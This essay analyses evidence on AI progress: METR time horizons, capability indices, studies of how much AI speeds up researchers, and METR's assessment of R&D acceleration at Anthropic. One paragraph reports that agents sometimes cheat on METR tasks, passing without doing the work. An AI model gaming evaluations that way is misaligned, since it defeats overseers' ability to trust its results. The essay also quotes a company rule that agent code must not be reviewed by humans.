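Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The success rate is 80% when α × (log h − log t) is 1.39. With natural logarithms and an α of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller α flattens the curve and makes that fraction smaller. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and, according to Naam, an 80% horizon of about three hours.

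The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

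A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work before it gets stuck. Agents usually complete tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon describes tasks of that length overall, not each individual task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

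Hours look like a better unit than points, because they have a true zero and everyone knows what twice as many hours means. But Lewis shows that using them as units of capability can give implausible results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 minutes that AI had gained up to Opus 4.5, yet few people would say that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only 1.3 doublings.

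According to Lewis, the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to that person's ability. A problem that takes a mathematics student an hour might take a beginner months of study, but one would hesitate to call the student hundreds of times more capable. If Lewis is right, steady growth in AI capability would look exponential when measured in human hours, even though AI progress was not speeding up. However, employers pay for labour by the hour, so there is a reason to count hours when estimating how much labour AI could replace, even if hours are a poor unit of ability.

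Apart from the logarithm, the two scales largely agree. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Each doubling then takes about 0.19 units, and a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the published index, as Naam reports it, is five points per doubling. The straight line on one graph and the explosive curve on the other are therefore mostly the same data on different axes. The agreement is good evidence that both scales put models in roughly the right order. It is much weaker evidence that either has the right spacing, because both use the same kind of curve and similar kinds of tasks.

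### The top of METR's range

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if its collection includes enough tasks that the model usually fails. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four in 2025, a range in which METR's original collection had just 14 tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger collection, and most of the new values fell inside the old confidence intervals.

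Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks in the larger collection, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on the model's horizon. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

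Estimates near the top of the scale also depend on how the model does on easy tasks. According to Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis attributes this to METR's mix of tasks. The short tasks separate strong and weak models less sharply than the long ones do, but a single slope has to fit both.

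Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's reviewers look for runs in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task properly. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Adding more tasks would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a success, and a run in which the agent cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

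In November METR published results on a new set of tasks, including some that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If so, the trend has continued well beyond the old limit of 16 hours. These longer horizons depend more on estimates of human time, since few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

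Kinniment and colleagues also gave models work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that a takeoff forecast has to cover, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

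### From clean tasks to real jobs

METR's older tasks are unusually tidy. A program can score them, the instructions are complete, and the agent doesn't have to cooperate with anyone. Mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and hardly any task requires careful use of a limited resource. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin takes these differences from METR's own list and concludes that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR agrees with part of the criticism. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests.

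METR's human times also come from contractors who start each task with little or no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced member of the team might do the same work much faster. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors. METR originally counted only successful attempts when measuring human time, so a task that most people failed could still count as short. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers other fields, treats a low human success rate as a sign that the task is longer. METR found similar exponential trends in those fields, but the horizons varied widely.

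None of this would matter much if forecasters could observe AI doing actual research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provided some data of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review the tasks its researchers had given coding agents and to estimate how long each would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Even among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

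In November OpenAI published a follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with data up to October. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI. The other two come from a rough calculation that treats every task as having the middle length of its band, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
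| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so they still succeed reliably only on very short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the two bands. Still, both horizons come from the same four percentages, so anyone who measures progress in real research has to choose which one to use.

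Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. A company that delegates more monitoring will therefore see its overall success rate rise even if its models don't improve. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could also hide progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve.

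### A gap of 33 or 41 times

Naam uses these data to argue that the benchmark trends badly mislead forecasters. He puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, he estimates about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The corresponding benchmark horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

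Naam derived those hours from ECI scores, at five points per doubling; METR did not measure them. The gap therefore depends partly on the spacing of the scale. In September he used the same rule to get 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a doubling took ten points in that range instead of five, Astra's figure would be 6.6 hours. That change in spacing would remove less than half of the gap. The gap also seems smaller at 50% success. If METR's working week for Astra means 40 hours at 50% success, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's data imply.

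Much of the reply to Naam follows from how METR and OpenAI define their tasks. METR gives agents complete instructions for tasks that it knows people can do, while a researcher may type a vague request, leave out something important or ask for the impossible. If a tenth of OpenAI's requests were impossible, excluding them would raise the rough estimate of the 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to 26. That increase is much smaller than a factor of 33, and Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes such an adjustment. Researchers can also step in when an agent would eventually have succeeded without them, which METR's set-up doesn't allow.

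The speed of experts could matter far more. METR's hours are the time a contractor new to the project would take. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would take, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take a contractor 160 minutes. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33 times to 3.3 times for OpenAI and from 41 times to 4.1 times for Google. But tenfold is the largest difference Naam mentions, and OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take", without specifying how well that person knows the project. An AI classifier's estimates could also be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

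Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean researchers can hand over several hours of work and rely on the result. His stronger claim, that METR's chart is wrong, doesn't follow, because the chart and the company data measure different quantities. Naam wrote in September that the comparison was not like for like. The company data are more relevant to a takeoff forecast, though, so a forecaster who starts from METR's trend needs a way to convert it into the quantity the company data measure.

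If the gap between the benchmark and real work were constant, forecasters could correct for it with a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations. If so, a fixed delay would not be enough. A direct test would be to time both the company's own staff and outside contractors on a sample of the requests that researchers actually make.

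## How much AI speeds up researchers

AI that can do more research tasks brings takeoff closer only if it speeds up research. People use "speed-up" and "productivity gain" for three different quantities. The task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI. Research uplift is how many times as much work a researcher gets done overall with AI. Acceleration is how many times faster AI improves. The three can differ widely at the same company. Under plausible assumptions, AI that makes coding ten times faster makes AI progress only about 1.25 times as fast.

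### From a faster task to a faster researcher

Suppose a researcher has ten hours of work, half of it coding and half of it other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI makes the coding ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. The coding now takes half an hour and the other work still takes five hours, so the researcher finishes in 5.5 hours and is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the factor would only be 2. In general, if a share β of the work becomes g times faster,

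speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − β + β/g)

This assumes that the researcher keeps coding and other work in the same proportions. But cheap code can replace some of the other work. Instead of thinking hard about which of five experiments to run, a researcher might code all five. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard formula for the uplift U of someone who divides their time in the best way:

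U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, U is 1.8 when σ is 0, 2.3 when σ is 0.5, 3.2 when σ is 1 (where the formula becomes g^β) and 5.5 when σ is 2. The same tenfold speed-up on tasks can therefore lead to anywhere from less than twice to more than five times as much research, depending on σ.

Estimates of the speed-up also depend on how the question is worded. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates several meanings of uplift. One is how much faster all employees would have to work to make up for losing AI. Another is how many times more employees the company would need. The second number should be larger, because ten times as many people are less useful than the same people working ten times as fast. A third is how much longer last week's work would have taken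 without AI. This tends to exaggerate the benefit, because people with AI take on tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. If nobody would have spent four years on them, the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

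### From researchers to AI progress

Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and AI that helps them code doesn't give them more chips. Redwood Research suggests that the speed of software research is roughly

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

with both quantities stated as multiples of their earlier values. If researchers become 1.8 times as fast and compute stays the same, software research goes 1.38 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not make any larger. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 1.38 + ⅓, or about 1.25 times as fast.

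The exponents are guesses, and they greatly affect how much uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The required uplift is about 5.3-fold with an exponent of 0.55, 3.7-fold with 0.7, and 21-fold with 0.3. According to Redwood Research, the AI Futures Model implies around eightfold. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed, which would be about 40-fold, since its staff had estimated fourfold. The formula above gives 40-fold only if the exponent on labour is lowered to about 0.25. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its figure.

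The split between algorithms and training runs is also uncertain, because some algorithmic gains may grow with the size of the training run.

### METR's trials

METR ran its first trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

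METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups therefore worked an estimated 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include a slowdown.

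METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

The measured speed-up can depend heavily on which tasks a developer includes in the trial. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Together they take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is zero.

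Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Others left tasks unfinished if they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The first trial is out of date, and the second is better evidence that AI has become more helpful than of how helpful it now is.

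METR is considering designs that avoid some of these problems. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but developers would no longer be doing their own work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none, which would stop people from holding back individual tasks. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

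A cheaper method uses records of past work. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR found that these estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people had spent. METR's *Notes* presents the method as a way to find an upper limit on productivity gains, since it covers only tasks for which people chose to use the agent. If those tasks had made up half of someone's work, the formula for fixed proportions would give an overall speed-up of 1.2 to 1.9.

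Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. That trial found a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, but the comparison is a reason to suspect that the later estimates are too high as well.

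### More code, but not as many more releases

Company records avoid one problem with trials, because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before the developer merges it. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

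AI may not account for all of that. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output since before they used AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. Without the adjustment for calendar months, the estimate is 1.72-fold. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started using it, give average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods miss part of the effect because they treat the steep rise in early 2026 as a calendar effect instead of an effect of AI.

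Developers who know that their company counts pull requests can split their work into smaller ones. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But He and colleagues couldn't measure the value of the added code. They regard their results as an upper bound rather than a typical case because the company had unusually good conditions, with no limit on spending for AI tools. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant.

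Code review became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though this would not reveal code that works now but is hard to maintain. Some companies go further. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," as quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

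*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains through later stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of code autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

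| What the developer produces | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3× |

The productivity gain from AI looks enormous when measured in lines of code, but is 30% when measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that the next stage requires, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

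However, each release might now contain more improvements, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Neither study covers AI research specifically, where a company may run experimental code once and never release it.

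### Kwa's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in an earlier period, which the page gives as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa tried to work out what research uplift the figure implies.

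He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If σ is 1, they still spend half their time coding, and the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The result doesn't depend heavily on σ, unlike in the example with a tenfold task speed-up. This is because Kwa starts from the amount of code, which depends on both how fast people code and how much time they choose to spend coding. If code can't replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for the amount of code to rise eightfold. If code replaces other work easily, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

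| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row, partly because output happens to rise by a factor near e², or 7.4, where σ has almost no effect. Kwa also uses the table to rule out low values of σ, since he doubts that Anthropic's researchers code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found would require a speed-up of about 270-fold. But Kwa's elasticity is between a researcher's coding and their other work, while the one from GitHub is between AI output and the human effort at the next stage.

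The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

Kwa also considers a version in which AI helps less with code where mistakes do more harm, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. The uplift would be lower still if AI makes code longer. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long to do the same thing, real output rose only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also write code they barely need, or write more than is useful because they enjoy working with AI. The last possibility undermines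 the method, because Kwa infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it.

Kwa still thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely, and his central estimate for coding agents alone is 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6.

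Other estimates for Anthropic differ by even more. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research guesses about 1.55 times, and criticises Anthropic for not explaining what it asked staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, also questions the use of staff surveys, because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers.

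Under Redwood Research's conversion, an uplift of 1.55 makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, an uplift of 2.5 makes it 1.4 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 makes it 1.75 times as fast. All three are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, so the statement does little to narrow down how much AI helps each researcher.

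### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development is done at each level of automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a person. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

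Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that there is no standard method for other companies to follow. A new rating model might judge the same work differently, so part of a rise in the index could come from the change of model.

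Even an accurate estimate of the share of work Claude does isn't enough to determine the speed-up, which also depends on how long people spend supervising that work. If the 26% refers to time and Claude's part now takes people no time, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.35. The speed-up falls to 1.15 if supervising Claude's part takes half as long as doing it used to, and there is no speed-up if supervising takes just as long.

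The share can also rise because Claude takes on extra work. Suppose a company does 100 tasks a month without AI in the lead, then adds 35 small clean-up tasks that Claude leads. Claude now leads 26% of all tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before. The index can also miss gains, because AI may save a lot of time on tasks where it collaborates but doesn't lead.

A share also can't exceed 100%. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May and, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), over 90% of its code contributions in September. These shares can't rise much further, however much faster the company's programmers become. To turn the automation index into an estimate of uplift, Anthropic would have to report how many hours people spend on the work Claude leads, how many hours the same work would have taken them without Claude, and how much of it they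 would have done at all.

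## Whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated

Acceleration is the factor by which AI progress has sped up. Forecasters can predict it from research uplift, but the prediction depends heavily on guesses about how research effort turns into progress. They can also look for acceleration directly in the trend of a capability index, which avoids those guesses but doesn't show why a trend got steeper. In autumn 2026 METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, then estimated how much of it came from AI.

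### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They were concerned that AI that greatly speeds up AI development could suddenly bring extreme and risky capabilities.

Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it had trained models over the years, and compute figures for different kinds of training. According to METR's list, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, they also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents, counts of code and surveys of staff. They held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff frequently, collected data and did some of the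 analysis, so the assessment was less independent of the company than an audit of finished accounts would be.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's own tests. According to *epoch ai*, a page of notes on Epoch AI's work, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

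METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic's models gained about as much as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for doubts about the index itself.

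The team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. New ideas get harder to find, and progress depends partly on training compute, so other inputs would have to grow greatly to double the rate of overall progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to accelerate by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Attributing the acceleration to AI

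Apart from AI, the obvious possible cause of an acceleration was training compute, since larger training runs produce more capable models. But Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025. Because steady growth in compute gives steady progress, compute could have caused an acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR was confident that it had not.

METR relied on judgement for the rest. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that this share is about 80%. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

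Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they got about 12 times as much done as they would without AI. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

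METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor. The last column of the table shows what the answers would imply if they were true, using Redwood Research's conversion, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

| When in 2026 | Model staff were using | Self-reported uplift | Implied acceleration |
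|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2× | 1.3 |
| March | Claude Mythos Preview | 4× | 1.8 |
| A few months before October | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6× | 2.1 |
| October | Most capable internal model | about 12× | 2.9 |

The October answers imply an acceleration well above METR's estimate. Staff may exaggerate, as METR's trials with programmers suggest, or the conversion may be too generous. Timing also matters, because a model that finishes training in October reflects research from the months before, when staff reported smaller gains. Even their own answers for the start of the period imply an acceleration of no more than about 1.3. AI therefore can't have caused most of a near-doubling in late 2025, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at that time.

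Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the measured acceleration to the uplift it would require. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. If the overall pace of progress has doubled while compute has kept growing at its old pace, software must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally to software research, so the speed of research grows with the square root of labour. On that assumption, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.

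Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. She roughly estimates today's uplift at tenfold, as if researchers had ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up without AI, however many people it hired.

Cotra's tenfold estimate is several times Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for coding agents at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the difference could come from the stronger models Anthropic has built since then, but much of it comes from attributing nearly all of the acceleration to AI. Suppose other causes had already raised progress to 1.2 times its old rate, and algorithms account for two thirds of progress. Software would then be improving 1.3 times as fast as before without AI and 2.5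 times as fast with it. AI would have sped up software research 1.9-fold, which takes an uplift of 3.7 by Cotra's square rule, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra notes that her estimate agrees well with the Slack polls, but the agreement has limited value because her estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions and METR barely trusts the poll answers.

### Choices behind the figure of 1.9

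Acceleration is measured here as the ratio of the growth rate after a break to the rate before it, so it depends on the date chosen for the break. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. An analyst who puts the break six months too early, in April 2025, includes half a year of slow growth in the later period. The later rate then comes out at 16 points a year, and the acceleration at 1.6 instead of 1.9. Searching for the date that gives the sharpest break risks overstating the acceleration, because with noisy scores the search will usually find some acceleration even if the true rate never changed.

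Estimates of acceleration depend just as much on the earlier period used for comparison. METR's overall judgement compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Cotra describes it as a comparison with the previous twelve months. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below what one should have expected, an acceleration of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani mention the related possibility that Anthropic understated its earlier progress.

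METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the system card published with Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR's data included three recent unreleased Anthropic models. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Mowshowitz argues that these models make it hard to believe that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress then continued at its old rate, which would be a plausible reading of the released models alone.

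A single jump and a lasting change in pace look alike at first. Suppose one index normally rises 10 points a year but also jumps once by 9 points, while another has permanently sped up to 19 points a year. Both gain 19 points in the year of the jump, but in the following year the first gains 10 and the second 19. Models 2 to 4 are useful for telling the two apart because they came after the possible jump, though they cover only a few months.

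Including unreleased models also requires dating every model the same way. Companies often finish a model months before they release it. If an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, a gain that took twelve months can seem to have taken ten, which overstates the recent rate of progress by a fifth.

The ratio also depends on how the index is spaced and which tests it includes. A scale that stretches its upper part can make steady progress look like acceleration. AECI consists mainly of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Models may be improving more slowly at work where success is harder to check, such as choosing research directions, and that work could limit how far AI can take over research.

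METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, Anthropic may soon automate more of its research, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. METR doesn't quantify any of these reasons, so readers can't tell whether they outweigh the reasons the estimate might be too high.

### Explanations that need little help from AI

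Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in May before most of METR's data existed, considered why Claude Mythos Preview had done so well. On Anthropic's index, Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with competitors and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. Such a jump would let Anthropic reach some capabilities sooner than it otherwise would have, but the company couldn't keep repeating it.

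Todd doubted that AI was the cause, because Redwood Research's estimate of the uplift implied that overall progress was only about 1.2 times as fast. Later evidence weakens two of his explanations. Several more models have followed Mythos, so chance in a single result can't account for the trend, and METR found no speed-up in the growth of training compute.
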